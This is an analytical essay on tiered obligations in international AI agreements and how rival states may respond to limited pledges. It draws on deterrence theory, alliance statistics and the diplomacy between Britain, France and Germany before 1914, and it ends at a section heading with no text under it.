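# Tiered obligations in multilateral AI agreements and their effect on rival escalation

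## What is a tiered agreement, and what counts as escalation?

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to pass the weapons on. Every other state that joins promises not to make or accept nuclear weapons and must let inspectors check its civilian nuclear plants.

Tiered obligations are duties, rights or restrictions that differ between groups of states under one agreement or several linked ones. Governments have begun to build such arrangements for artificial intelligence, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further. Partners in these arrangements often give only a limited pledge, which is a commitment that falls short of a full promise of support in its scope, conditions or legal force. A rival is a state that competes with the agreement's leaders and is either outside the agreement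 or in a lower tier. The effect of a limited pledge on a rival is disputed. It may hold the rival back, but it may also convince the rival that others are combining against it and so provoke the response the partners hoped to prevent.

### How agreements sort states

Drafters have drawn the line between tiers in roughly four ways.

- By capability at a fixed date: under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.
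- By political alignment: the researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies for frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day), one of several schemes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys. Pax Silica, the US-led grouping of AI partners, rests on a similar idea.
- By the size of an activity: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, would ban AI training runs above set thresholds.
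- By party or non-party status: the same draft would restrict non-parties' access to cloud computing, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, who compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals.

These lines differ in how easily a state can cross them. The upper tier of the NPT is permanently closed to new states because it includes only those that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. A state can change its party status by joining, and its position under a size threshold by running smaller or larger projects. Alignment is harder for a state to change alone because the leaders of the group decide who counts as aligned. A rival that can improve its position on its own has an alternative to fighting the arrangement.

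A threshold can also create tiers that aren't written into the agreement. A cap on training runs formally applies to every party, but it restricts only those states where somebody could exceed it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, reports that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Most states would therefore give up nothing by signing.

### The tier and the strength of the duty

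The tier determines which duty a state owes, but not the legal strength of that duty. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legal strength into obligation (whether the rule is legally binding), precision (how exactly it specifies the conduct) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret or apply it). Any of these can be high while the others are low. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security, is moderately precise but not legally binding. A non-binding text can have the same content as a treaty.

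A coarser scale is more useful for AI agreements. The lowest tier is a political statement, in which a government announces what it intends to do. A binding rule adds a legal duty. A verified rule adds a way for others to check compliance, and an enforced rule adds a penalty that somebody can impose on a violator. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left coercive enforcement out of their definition because almost no international institution would meet that standard.

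Tier and strength vary independently:

| Commitment | Who carries it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act | All signatories alike | Political statement |
| NPT: do not transfer nuclear weapons | Upper tier | Binding rule, with no inspection clause |
| NPT: negotiate in good faith on disarmament | All parties | Binding rule, with no inspection clause |
| NPT: do not make or acquire nuclear weapons | Lower tier | Verified rule |
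| MIRI draft: no training above the thresholds | All parties | Verified rule, if adopted |
| MIRI draft: restricted access to chips and cloud computing | Non-parties | Enforced by refusing supply, if adopted |

The last row is unusual because a non-party has no obligations under the agreement, yet can face its harshest measure. The NPT has a milder version of this. Its parties may not supply nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not that state has joined the treaty, unless inspections cover the material.

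Researchers disagree about whether AI agreements can reach the upper half of the scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in usable form, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Koopmanschap and Barten think cruder methods would be enough for any facility already under monitoring: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and, in the worst case, cutting the power. The two positions are closer than they appear, because switching off a data centre is reliable but very expensive, and Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not whether a government would admit the inspectors.

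The strength of an obligation can also change over time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer imposed binding duties in vague language, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules. A rival therefore has some reason to consider how a weak AI pledge might change.

### Why the agreements are about chips

Most AI proposals regulate compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, through the specialised chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons for doing so. Large training runs need so much hardware and electricity that outsiders can detect them. A seller can withhold a physical chip, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a copied model. Processing power is easy to measure, and a few firms dominate the chip supply chain.

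The supply chain for advanced AI chips is extremely concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten list one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML, in the Netherlands), three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Governments with authority over those firms can push another state into a lower tier even if that state hasn't signed the agreement. They could not have done this for a ban on cyberattacks, which has no comparable group of suppliers.

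Compute becomes a less reliable basis for tiers over time, though. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a threshold of 10^25 operations appears in existing rules such as the EU's AI Act. A model that needs that much compute today would need about 4 × 10^23 operations in three years at the slow rate, and less than 5 × 10^19 at the fast rate. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long a given threshold would remain a useful line between tiers. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers (inference scaling), which a training threshold does not count. And a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

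### Deterrence, assurance and the security dilemma

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something by holding means of coercion in reserve. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion 2025), a primer from a think tank that wants fewer US commitments abroad, gives the standard division into deterrence by denial, which means convincing the adversary that the attempt would fail, and deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that the harm it would suffer would outweigh the gain. Compellence is the harder task of making a state change what it is already doing. Much of what people call deterrence in AI policy is closer to compellence, since the rival is already building AI.

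A threat works only if the target expects restraint to keep it safe. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War strategy, observed that "one more step and I'll shoot" needs an unspoken assurance, "And if you stop I won't." The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this conditional promise to an adversary from a general easing of suspicion between states and from a promise to defend an ally. These are easy to confuse in tiered agreements, because the words that reassure a partner may alarm the rival. The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion, that whatever a state does to make its threat more credible and more severe tends to weaken the matching assurance. For example, the years a state spends building export controls make them look formidable, but also make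 its promise to lift them look doubtful.

Even states with no wish to attack can end up here. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the classic account: much of what a state does for its own safety makes others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy able to do that could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its colonies. Jervis models the problem with the Stag Hunt, in which hunters eat well if all of them cooperate (C) but each can defect (D) to chase a rabbit. Write CD for the case where a state cooperates and the other defects, and so on. If the state puts the chance of the other's cooperation at p, cooperating pays when

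p × CC + (1 − p) × CD > p × DC + (1 − p) × DD,

which, since CC is worth more than DC in this game, rearranges to

p > (DD − CD) / ((DD − CD) + (CC − DC)).

Jervis only ranks the outcomes: CC, then DC, DD and CD. Give them the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 for illustration, and the state needs to think cooperation at least an even bet. Now make betrayal much worse, so that CD is worth −5. The state needs seven chances in eight. Nobody has become more aggressive; one side has more to lose by trusting. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheating a cooperator is the best result of all, no value of p is high enough in a single round.)

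In AI, cooperating means holding back, and Barnett notes that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Inspection helps by raising p. According to Jervis, inspection can relieve immediate fears and give warning, but it cannot show what another government will want in ten years.

Encirclement is the belief that others are combining around a state to constrain or defeat it. Jervis thought the dilemma insoluble where each state expects many others to join an attack on it. His example is Winston Churchill, who as head of the British navy counted even the warships of small countries as a danger, because purchase, diplomacy or pressure might turn them against Britain: "It is sport to them. It is death to us." This is a problem for tiered agreements, because a minor partner's modest pledge can look harmless to that partner and still lead a rival to count it as a possible enemy.

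McCallion, following Jervis, contrasts the Second World War, where the failure was to stand firm too late against an aggressor, with the First, where each side's defensive preparations prompted more from the other. Firmness is suitable against an aggressor but disastrous against a rival that is only preparing to defend itself. Governments have no rule for telling which they face, because nobody can see the rival's intentions.

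### The escalation ladder

Escalation here means a rival's move to a more damaging or more dangerous response. *Back to the Brink*, a study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), adds that a change of behaviour is escalation when at least one other state sees it as crossing a threshold. A government can therefore escalate without knowing it, and signing a tiered agreement may itself count as escalation. The start of violence is a poor baseline for measuring escalation, since the same study found that 45% of more than 450 international crises since the First World War involved no violence. RAND, a US research organisation, calls the tools that states use below the threshold of violence "measures short of war".

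The image of a ladder comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Applied to AI agreements, it looks like this:

| Rung | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Official condemnation, complaints in international bodies | Bargaining, a domestic audience |
| Counter-coalition | A rival grouping with its own money, staff or duties | Diplomacy planned before the agreement |
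| Economic retaliation | New export bans or tariffs aimed at members | A separate trade dispute |
| Faster or secret development | State spending or chip purchases above the earlier trend; undeclared data centres | Commercial demand, private smuggling |
| Sabotage | An attack on chip plants, data centres or their software, traced to the state | Crime, accident, a third country |
| Force | A blockade or a military strike | An older territorial quarrel |

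States need not move up the rungs in order, and they can be on several at once. In each row, the evidence is a change from what the rival was already doing, preferably one that targets the agreement's members specifically. Barnett warns that states which foresee a ban may stockpile compute before it takes effect, so counting from the day of signature would miss part of the reaction.

A hostile statement alone is weak evidence of a government's motives, because very different governments would make the same one. During the US Senate's hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis quotes the exchange as a failure of empathy, because Acheson treated an objection as proof of aggressive plans when a frightened state would have objected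 too. A state that merely wanted better terms would also have objected. If a government that felt encircled would protest 90% of the time, and one that was only bargaining would protest 80% of the time, then a protest raises the probability that the government feels encircled from 50% to only about 53%. A costly act, such as giving up a profitable export market, is better evidence of which kind of government it is.

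A lack of visible escalation is just as hard to interpret, especially when the concern is secret development. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become unreliable below that size. They also report that the research group Epoch AI tried to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and matched 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unidentified owners. People may be easier to track than hardware. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to move the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed.

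## How does a limited pledge change what a rival does?

When partners sign a limited pledge, the rival has to guess why they stopped short of full support. They may want little, or they may want much more than they have agreed to so far. The rival can seldom tell which from the text, because partners often limit a pledge for reasons that have more to do with each other than with the rival.

### Abandonment and entrapment

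*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that allies have. One is abandonment, where an ally fails to help when the time comes. The other is entrapment, where an ally drags a state into a conflict over something that state does not care about. A firm promise eases the partner's fear of abandonment, but it makes entrapment more likely for the state that gives it, because a partner that is sure of support can take more risks. A loose promise leaves the partner more careful and more anxious.

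Snyder connected this to the security dilemma between adversaries, in which a government chooses between firmness and conciliation. Firmness towards the rival reassures a nervous partner, but it alarms the rival and may embolden the partner. If the government conciliates the rival, the partner wonders whether its ally will betray it. A limited pledge is often a compromise between these pressures, so a rival that treats it as a statement of the coalition's plans may be reading too much into it.

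A weak promise of support can be safer than a strong one. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, a game-theory paper co-written by Scott Wolford, starts from the usual trade-off: a promise of support discourages opponents from using force, but it also encourages the ally to escalate if an opponent starts a dispute anyway. Because an ally that doubts its support has more reason to settle, the paper concludes that unreliable alliances can discourage war.

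Fear of abandonment can also lead a state to provoke rivals before anyone has promised to protect it. In *Fighting to Be Friends*, a more recent formal model, a state that wants a patron's protection has to convince the patron that they want the same things. It can do this by conceding more to the patron's existing allies and making harsher demands on the patron's rivals. In the model, this can end in war even when the two sides that fight know everything about each other. The paper gives China's intervention in the Korean War as an example. A lower-tier state that hopes for promotion in an AI arrangement might have a similar motive to antagonise the coalition's rival, which would then face hostility from a government to which the coalition had promised very little.

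### Conditional and vague pledges

A government can limit a military pledge by narrowing the event that triggers it, or by leaving itself free to stay out even after the trigger. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, calls the first kind of pledge conditional and the second probabilistic. Under a conditional pledge, the ally must fight only if the adversary attacks first. The 1954 treaty between the United States and the Republic of China on Taiwan was probabilistic. Each side undertook to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which left the US Congress free to refuse. The Triple Alliance of 1882 between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy was also probabilistic, because its members had to help only if the attack was unprovoked, and each could judge that for itself.

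Such clauses are common. Benson's *Constructing International Security* (2012) counts 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that aimed to deter threats to an ally. Of these, 74 promised to defend the ally no matter what, 139 promised help only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 left it unclear whether help would come at all.

Benson thinks vague pledges are sometimes the best choice, although they have a bad reputation, largely because many people blame Britain's loose tie to France and Russia for the outbreak of war in 1914. According to the publisher's summary of his book, the choice depends on how well the defender can observe the hostilities that lead to war, how it views the possible settlements, how secure its ally is, and how strong the defender is. Observation matters because a defender that promises to help the victim of an attack must know who attacked. Secret AI development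 would be a poor trigger for a pledge, since a government could not be sure that it had happened.

### What a rival learns from a pact

Take a rival that can either hold back its AI programme or accelerate it, and that does not know whether the coalition it faces is hostile or has limited aims. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| | Coalition is hostile | Coalition has limited aims |
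|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | −10 | +2 |
| Rival accelerates | −4 | −1 |

Let q be the chance, in the rival's estimate, that the coalition is hostile. Holding back is worth −10q + 2(1 − q), which comes to 2 − 12q. Accelerating is worth −4q − (1 − q), or −1 − 3q. The rival does better by accelerating when

−1 − 3q > 2 − 12q, that is, when q > 1/3.

Suppose the rival starts with q = 0.2 and holds back. The coalition then signs a pact with a new partner. The rival thinks that a hostile coalition would sign such a pact with probability 0.9 and a limited one with probability 0.4, since even a coalition with modest aims likes to have partners. Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

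q = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36.

The rival now accelerates. It still thinks the coalition is probably harmless, at odds of nearly two to one, but it would lose too much if it were wrong.

Next, the coalition makes a sacrifice to reassure the rival. A hostile coalition would do this with probability 0.2 and a limited one with probability 0.8. The rival's belief that the coalition is hostile falls to 0.072 / 0.584, or about 0.12, and the rival holds back again.

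Small changes in how the rival reads the pact alter the result. If it had thought that a limited coalition would sign with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, its belief would have risen only to 0.31 and it would not have accelerated. Minor pledges can also add up. If a rival starts with a belief of 0.05 and sees three such pacts, its belief rises to 0.11, then 0.21, then 0.37, assuming it treats each pact as separate evidence. If one powerful government pressed all three partners to sign, the later pacts would add little evidence, and a careful rival would discount them.

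The assurance works only because a hostile coalition would rarely give it. If a hostile coalition would give it with probability 0.75, the rival's estimate of the chance that the coalition is hostile drops only from 0.36 to about 0.35, and the rival keeps accelerating. Most friendly statements have this weakness, because a hostile coalition would be likely to make them too.

So far the pact has changed only what the rival believes, but a pact can also deter. Suppose the partners promise to impose a penalty of size c on a rival that accelerates. The rival then accelerates only when q is above (3 + c)/9, so at q = 0.36 any penalty larger than 0.24 deters it. In this example, a mild threat outweighs the alarm that the pact caused. But the threat needs the unspoken assurance that Schelling described, that the rival will avoid the penalty if it holds back. If the partners impose the same penalty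 either way, it no longer affects the rival's choice, and the threshold returns to 1/3.

A pact can also lower the threshold for acceleration if it makes the partners stronger, because the rival then loses more by wrongly trusting them, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt. If the loss from holding back against a hostile coalition rises from 10 to 16, the rival accelerates once q exceeds 1/5.

### What makes a signal costly

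In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a message believable. They can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops.

A vague pledge constrains a leader only loosely, because the leader can use its escape clause to justify not acting. Partners can still show that they take the partnership seriously by sinking large sums into joint chip plants, whatever the text obliges them to do. A rival judging their commitment should therefore consider their spending as well as the pledge's wording.

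Neither sinking costs nor tying hands automatically reassures a rival. Sunk costs do so only if they would hurt a coalition with hostile aims more than one with limited aims, as when a government gives up equipment useful mainly for an attack. A rich coalition can afford expensive gestures whatever its aims. Tying hands depends on leaders being punished at home for breaking a promise. A leader who promises to defend an ally and backs down may face that anger, but voters may be less inclined to punish one who promised restraint towards a rival and then got tougher.

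Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that real signals such as mobilising an army combine two effects. Mobilising costs money whatever happens next, and it also raises the chance of winning a war. Leaders do not bluff in models that treat these effects separately, but they can in Slantchev's model, which combines them, so even an expensive move can be a bluff. Joint chip production would likewise both signal commitment and add to what the partners could do if they turned out to be hostile.

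In *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, Kydd (2001) applied signalling to the admission of members, with NATO enlargement as his case. Candidates have to meet demanding standards before they can join. States committed to cooperation will make the effort and less committed states will not, so the standards help existing members tell them apart. For example, suppose existing members give a candidate an even chance of being cooperative, and cooperative states meet the standards with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.3. If the candidate meets them, the members' confidence that it is cooperative rises to 0.75.

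The dilemma in the title of Kydd's article is that enlargement can build trust among members but break it with a state left outside. Strict entry standards let members tell whether a candidate will be a good partner, but they don't let the outsider tell whether the enlarged group will be used against it. If it will be, a more cohesive group is a bigger danger. To reassure the outsider, the group would need to signal its aims separately, and it might have to choose a signal that its newest members dislike.

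### The statistical record

Researchers have used historical data for decades to test whether alliances prevent conflict. Much of this work uses the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which records what each military alliance requires of its members. Each observation is usually a directed dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one year, counted separately for each possible attacker. The outcome is a militarised dispute, which can range from a threat of force to a full war.

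Brett Ashley Leeds, who collected the ATOP data with colleagues, studied the years 1816 to 1944 in a 2003 article. According to Benson's summary, she found fewer attacks on states with defence pacts and more disputes where states had offensive or neutrality pacts. Jesse Johnson and Leeds again concluded in 2011 that defence pacts deter.

Benson objected that the ATOP categories mixed very different promises. He pointed to three "offensive" agreements: the Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy in 1939, an Anglo-French agreement of 1832, and the pact that followed the Crimean War in 1856. Together they accounted for 39% of the offensive alliances in the directed dyads before 1945, and for 60% of the conflicts that states with such alliances started. But the Pact of Steel covered any war, while the 1856 pact was meant to stop Russia from overturning a peace settlement.

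He therefore sorted the alliances again, for 1816 to 2000, by their trigger and by whether they aimed at deterrence or compellence. He then estimated how each type was related to the start of disputes, with standard controls:

| Type of pledge | When allies help | Number | Directed dyad-years | Relationship with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional compellent | In any war, including one they start | 33 | 2,661 | Members 249% more likely to start a dispute |
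| Conditional compellent | If the target refuses a stated demand | 19 | 35 | None discernible |
| Unconditional deterrent | On a threat, even before an attack | 64 | 12,842 | Can increase violent attacks on members |
| Conditional deterrent | Only if the adversary attacks | 139 | 77,450 | Outsiders 18% less likely to start a dispute with a member |
| Probabilistic deterrent | They may decide to stay out | 64 | 30,123 | No deterrent effect |

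(The table counts commitments, and one treaty can contain several, so the numbers differ a little from those in Benson's book.)

The percentages are relative to a small baseline. If a pair of states had a 1% chance of a dispute in a given year, an 18% reduction would bring it to 0.82%, and a 249% increase would bring it to about 3.5%. The 249% figure measures how alliance members act toward other states, so it is evidence of emboldened members rather than a provoked rival. The 18% figure does measure the rival's behavior, but much of what these pacts deterred was non-violent. Benson found that they protected mainly minor powers with a major-power ally against violent attack.

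Deterrent pledges limited by a clear trigger were associated with fewer attacks, but those limited by leaving the ally's help in doubt were not. Leaders may choose vague wording precisely when tensions are high or when they fear a counter-alliance, so Benson had expected no clear pattern, and the result does not show that vagueness provokes rivals. Pledges to act before any attack did worst among the deterrent types. Benson's explanation draws on Schelling's point that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike early.

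*Do Alliances Really Deter* (Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers, 2015) challenged the finding that alliances deter conflict. John Vasquez had long argued that an alliance often leads adversaries to form their own, leaving both sides better armed and less certain. The study examined ten-year periods, noted whether an alliance was new in the fifth year, and compared the amount of conflict before and after. It found that alliances did not deter conflict before the nuclear age. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* took this as a reason to judge alliances by other benefits, and noted that the study leaves out geostrategic benefits.

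In *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017), Leeds and Johnson replied that their result holds under many of their critics' changes to the research design, and they disputed whether the other changes were improvements. More data of the same kind is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ over whether it is fairer to compare allied states with unallied ones or to compare the same states before and after they find an ally.

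Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, used a formal model to decide which cases belong in the test, and concluded that both sides of the debate had included unsuitable ones. When he reanalysed their data, he found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke only where the states involved have no recent history of conflict or alliances. Where they have such a history, alliances deter. This fits the belief-updating example above. Old enemies already know a good deal about each other, so they learn little about intentions from a new pact, whereas the same pact can greatly change a rival's estimate when the states have no such history.

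### Why allied states look more endangered than they are

States seek allies when they already expect trouble, and this selection effect can make a useful alliance look harmful. Suppose that 100 states expect trouble and face a 20% risk of attack, while 900 others feel safe and face a 1% risk. If all of the first group find allies and the alliances halve their risk, allied states will still suffer attacks at a rate of 10%, ten times the rate among the rest.

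Benson notes that governments may be readiest to make their strongest promises when they think war is close, either as a last attempt to prevent it or as a plan for fighting it together. In an extreme case, Britain signed a pact with Poland on 25 August 1939, and Germany invaded Poland a week later. In a dataset, this appears as a defence pact followed at once by a war, but nobody thinks the pact created Germany's wish to invade.

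Comparing the same states before and after a pact controls for lasting differences between dangerous and quiet regions, but not for a rise in danger shortly before the pact, which is often why states sign. Any study of AI partnerships would face a similar problem. If governments form them because they expect a rival to race ahead, the rival's faster development afterwards is partly what they had foreseen.

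### The danger before a pact takes effect

Allies need time to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and more time to integrate their weapons and commands. In the meantime, the rival knows it will soon be weaker, and it can still act. Benson and Smith (2021) modelled this interval in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*.

In the model, a state bargains repeatedly with its rival over something worth 1 in each period, while trying to complete an alliance with a defender. Each attempt to complete the alliance succeeds with probability r. War would give the rival an expected share w before the alliance is complete, and a smaller share w′ afterwards. The rival values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

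The prospective allies can buy the rival off with generous terms while they wait. At most, they can give up everything in dispute during the current period. Even that is too little when

δr(w − w′) > (1 − δ)(1 − w).

The left side is the loss the rival expects if it lets the allies try again, and the right side is the most it can gain from concessions in the meantime. A larger shift in power or faster completion raises the left side.

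Suppose δ is 0.9, w is 0.5 and w′ is 0.3. The allies can keep the peace with concessions as long as r is no higher than about 0.28. A weaker alliance that does half as much damage to the rival's position raises w′ to 0.4 and the limit to about 0.56. With r at 0.4, the full alliance would lead the rival to attack unless the first attempt succeeded, so the chance of war would be 60%. With the weaker alliance, there would be no chance of war. Benson and Smith find that allies are often better off with the weaker version, even after counting the military benefit they give up.

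Above the limit, the chance of war is 1 − r, so war is less likely when the partners can complete the alliance almost at once and leave the rival little time to react. The worst case is a pact that forms quickly enough to alarm the rival but too slowly to be finished before the rival acts. Allies can shorten the interval by keeping the pact secret, and Benson and Smith give the Franco-Russian alliance of 1894 as an example. Otherwise, they can deliberately slow down. A reluctant ally may still join a risky pact in the hope that its partners will finish before the rival strikes.

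The model assumes that everyone already knows what everyone else wants, so assuring the rival of the coalition's good intentions, which solved the problem in the earlier example, doesn't help here. The rival attacks because of what the alliance will make possible, and only concessions, a smaller pact or different timing can change its mind. A government that treats a rival's reaction as a misunderstanding may end up explaining its intentions to an adversary that already understands them.

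A rival can also escalate without fearing for its own safety. Benson and Smith stress that even a purely defensive alliance can provoke an attack, because it would take away the rival's chance to coerce the protected state later. Escalation before a pact takes effect is therefore ambiguous evidence of encirclement, since it could come from a state that fears for its own safety or from one that is about to lose its hold over a neighbour.

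China's attack on Quemoy and other Nationalist-held islands in September 1954 is one of their cases. In July, the Communist Party's Central Committee had called breaking up the planned US treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's government the central task of its struggle against the United States. Many scholars regard the attack as an attempt to block that treaty, but the two governments still signed it, with an escape clause about constitutional processes. Because China attacked before the text was final, the case is better evidence of how a rival responds to the prospect of a pact than of how it responds to vague wording.

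Benson and Smith surveyed wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence of preventive strikes against an expected alliance. They contrast a united Germany's peaceful entry into NATO in 1990, which German loans and troop limits made easier, with Russia's war against Georgia in 2008. If they are right that allies usually adjust a pact to avoid provoking the rival, the record contains mostly the pacts that were least likely to provoke an attack. An average over those pacts would make a carelessly designed pact look safer than it is, which is the opposite bias from the selection described above.

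### From promises to fight to promises about technology

All the statistical findings concern military alliances. The data don't cover rivals that respond to a technology pact by building data centres faster or banning mineral exports. Neither the 18% reduction nor the finding that alliances failed to deter before the nuclear age gives an estimate of how rivals respond to AI partnerships, where the partners usually haven't promised to fight for anyone.

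The arguments about signals apply more widely, since they depend on what a rival can infer and not on the use of armies. Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs in crisis bargaining, and Martin's draft paper *International Institutions* (2010) extends the distinction to international institutions in general. A technology partnership can send both kinds of signal. It can also create fears of abandonment, since a partner may give up trade with the rival and then find that the coalition's leader has made a separate deal.

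Benson and Smith's model partly applies to technology pacts. Chip plants take years to build, so a rival has time to see a loss of power coming, but its options differ. A rival can sometimes keep a state out of a military alliance by starting a war with it, because governments hesitate to promise protection to a country that is already fighting. A rival facing a technology pact can stockpile chips or speed up its own programme, and both are far cheaper than war. The rarity of preventive war therefore does not imply that preventive acceleration will be rare. Concessions differ too, because the natural way to compensate the rival would be to keep selling it chips while the partners build, and the partners often want to restrict that trade.

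Supply restrictions hurt the rival from the start, rather than only if it acts, so their nearest military equivalent in Benson's data is the conditional compellent pledge. In 1832, Britain and France agreed to embargo Dutch ships and use French troops unless the Netherlands withdrew its forces from Belgian territory, so the Dutch government knew what would end the pressure. None of the 19 pledges of this type lasted more than six years, because they lapsed once the allies got what they had demanded. A chip restriction with no stated condition for its removal gives the rival no comparable way to end the pressure.

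## When have rivals read limited pledges as encirclement?

To learn what one government believed about one pact, historians need to know what its leaders said among themselves, which averages over hundreds of alliances cannot show. Two long disputes offer such evidence. Germany objected to Britain's ties to France and Russia before 1914, and Russia objected to NATO's ties to Russia's neighbours after the Cold War. The evidence is stronger for the first case because the German archives are open and the Russian ones are mostly closed. These cases can show how a rival came to interpret a limited pledge and how far that interpretation moved it to act. Because both disputes ended in war, they cannot show how often limited pledges provoke rivals.

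### Britain's half-promises to France and Russia

In April 1904, Britain and France settled many of their colonial disputes. France stopped contesting British control of Egypt, Britain left Morocco to France, and each agreed to give the other diplomatic support in carrying out the agreement. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1911) records that in November 1911 a member of parliament still asked whether diplomatic support included military and naval help. Britain's 1907 agreement with Russia promised even less in Europe, since it dealt only with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. The three countries became known as the Triple Entente, although only France and Russia, allies since 1894, were obliged to help each other in a war.

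When Sir Edward Grey became British foreign secretary in December 1905, Germany was challenging France in Morocco, partly to show the French that British friendship was worth little. The French ambassador, Paul Cambon, asked Grey whether Britain would support France in a war with Germany. According to the historian Otte's *Postponing the Evil Day*, Grey promised no more than benevolent neutrality but hinted that British opinion would side strongly with France if France was not the aggressor.

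Grey also let British and French officers keep planning how their forces might fight together. In a speech to the House of Commons on 3 August 1914, reprinted on the website The Lonsdale Battalion, he said the French had argued that without such planning Britain would be unable to help them even if it wanted to. He agreed on the understanding that nothing the officers discussed would bind either government. Most of the Cabinet knew nothing about the talks until 1911.

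In November 1912, Grey and Cambon set out that understanding in an exchange of letters. Grey's letter, which The Lonsdale Battalion also reproduces, left each government free to decide whether to send armed help. If either had reason to expect an unprovoked attack, the two would discuss whether to act together. Meanwhile, the French were concentrating their fleet in the Mediterranean and the British theirs in home waters, which left France's northern coast exposed unless the Royal Navy chose to guard it. Otte thinks Britain gained the advantages of a naval pact without the obligations. He denies that Britain had a moral obligation to France, though French diplomats said it did. The letters were not published until August 1914, but anyone could observe the fleets' positions before then.

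Otte calls Grey's policy "constructive ambiguity" and thinks it was deliberate. Grey wanted the French to feel safe enough to resist German pressure, but not so safe that they would provoke a war. To restrain Germany as well, he told its government in January 1906 that Britain could hardly stay neutral if Germany attacked France.

This worked to some extent with France. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote in his diary on 30 July 1914 that Britain's ambiguous attitude was the reason for his instructions to St Petersburg, which advised the Russians not to rush. It did not work with Russia. Otte writes that the Russian foreign minister assumed Britain would stay out but pressed for mobilisation anyway. Because Russia had already decided to act without British help, the threat of losing that help could not restrain it.

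### The assurance Germany asked for

Germany had a chance to get a promise of its own in February 1912, when Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek a bargain to slow the naval race. The German government wanted a neutrality treaty. According to a 1915 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, its first proposal would have required each country to observe "at least a benevolent neutrality" if the other went to war, and to try to keep the war from spreading. The British instead offered to make no unprovoked attack on Germany, to refrain from an aggressive policy, and to declare that none of their treaties or understandings aimed at aggression against Germany.

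The two formulas dealt with different fears. Britain was promising not to start a war, but German leaders were more worried about a war that began between Austria-Hungary and Russia and drew in France, and then Britain. A promise of British neutrality whatever happened would have eased that worry, but it would also have let Germany fight France without having to worry about Britain. In another speech that The Lonsdale Battalion reprints, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told a wartime audience that Germany had wanted a free hand to dominate Europe.

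According to another 1915 newspaper report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, Britain objected to a compromise limited to wars that Germany had not started because Germany would claim that any war had been forced on it. Benson described this difficulty with conditional pledges, which require somebody to judge who attacked. According to the same newspaper report, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, would recommend giving up the core of a new naval law only in return for absolute neutrality. The talks failed and the law went ahead.

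Both newspaper reports repeat official accounts that governments published during the war to justify themselves, so their claims about motives deserve little trust. But they agree on the main point, that Britain offered a pledge of non-aggression but Germany wanted one of neutrality.

### What the German government knew

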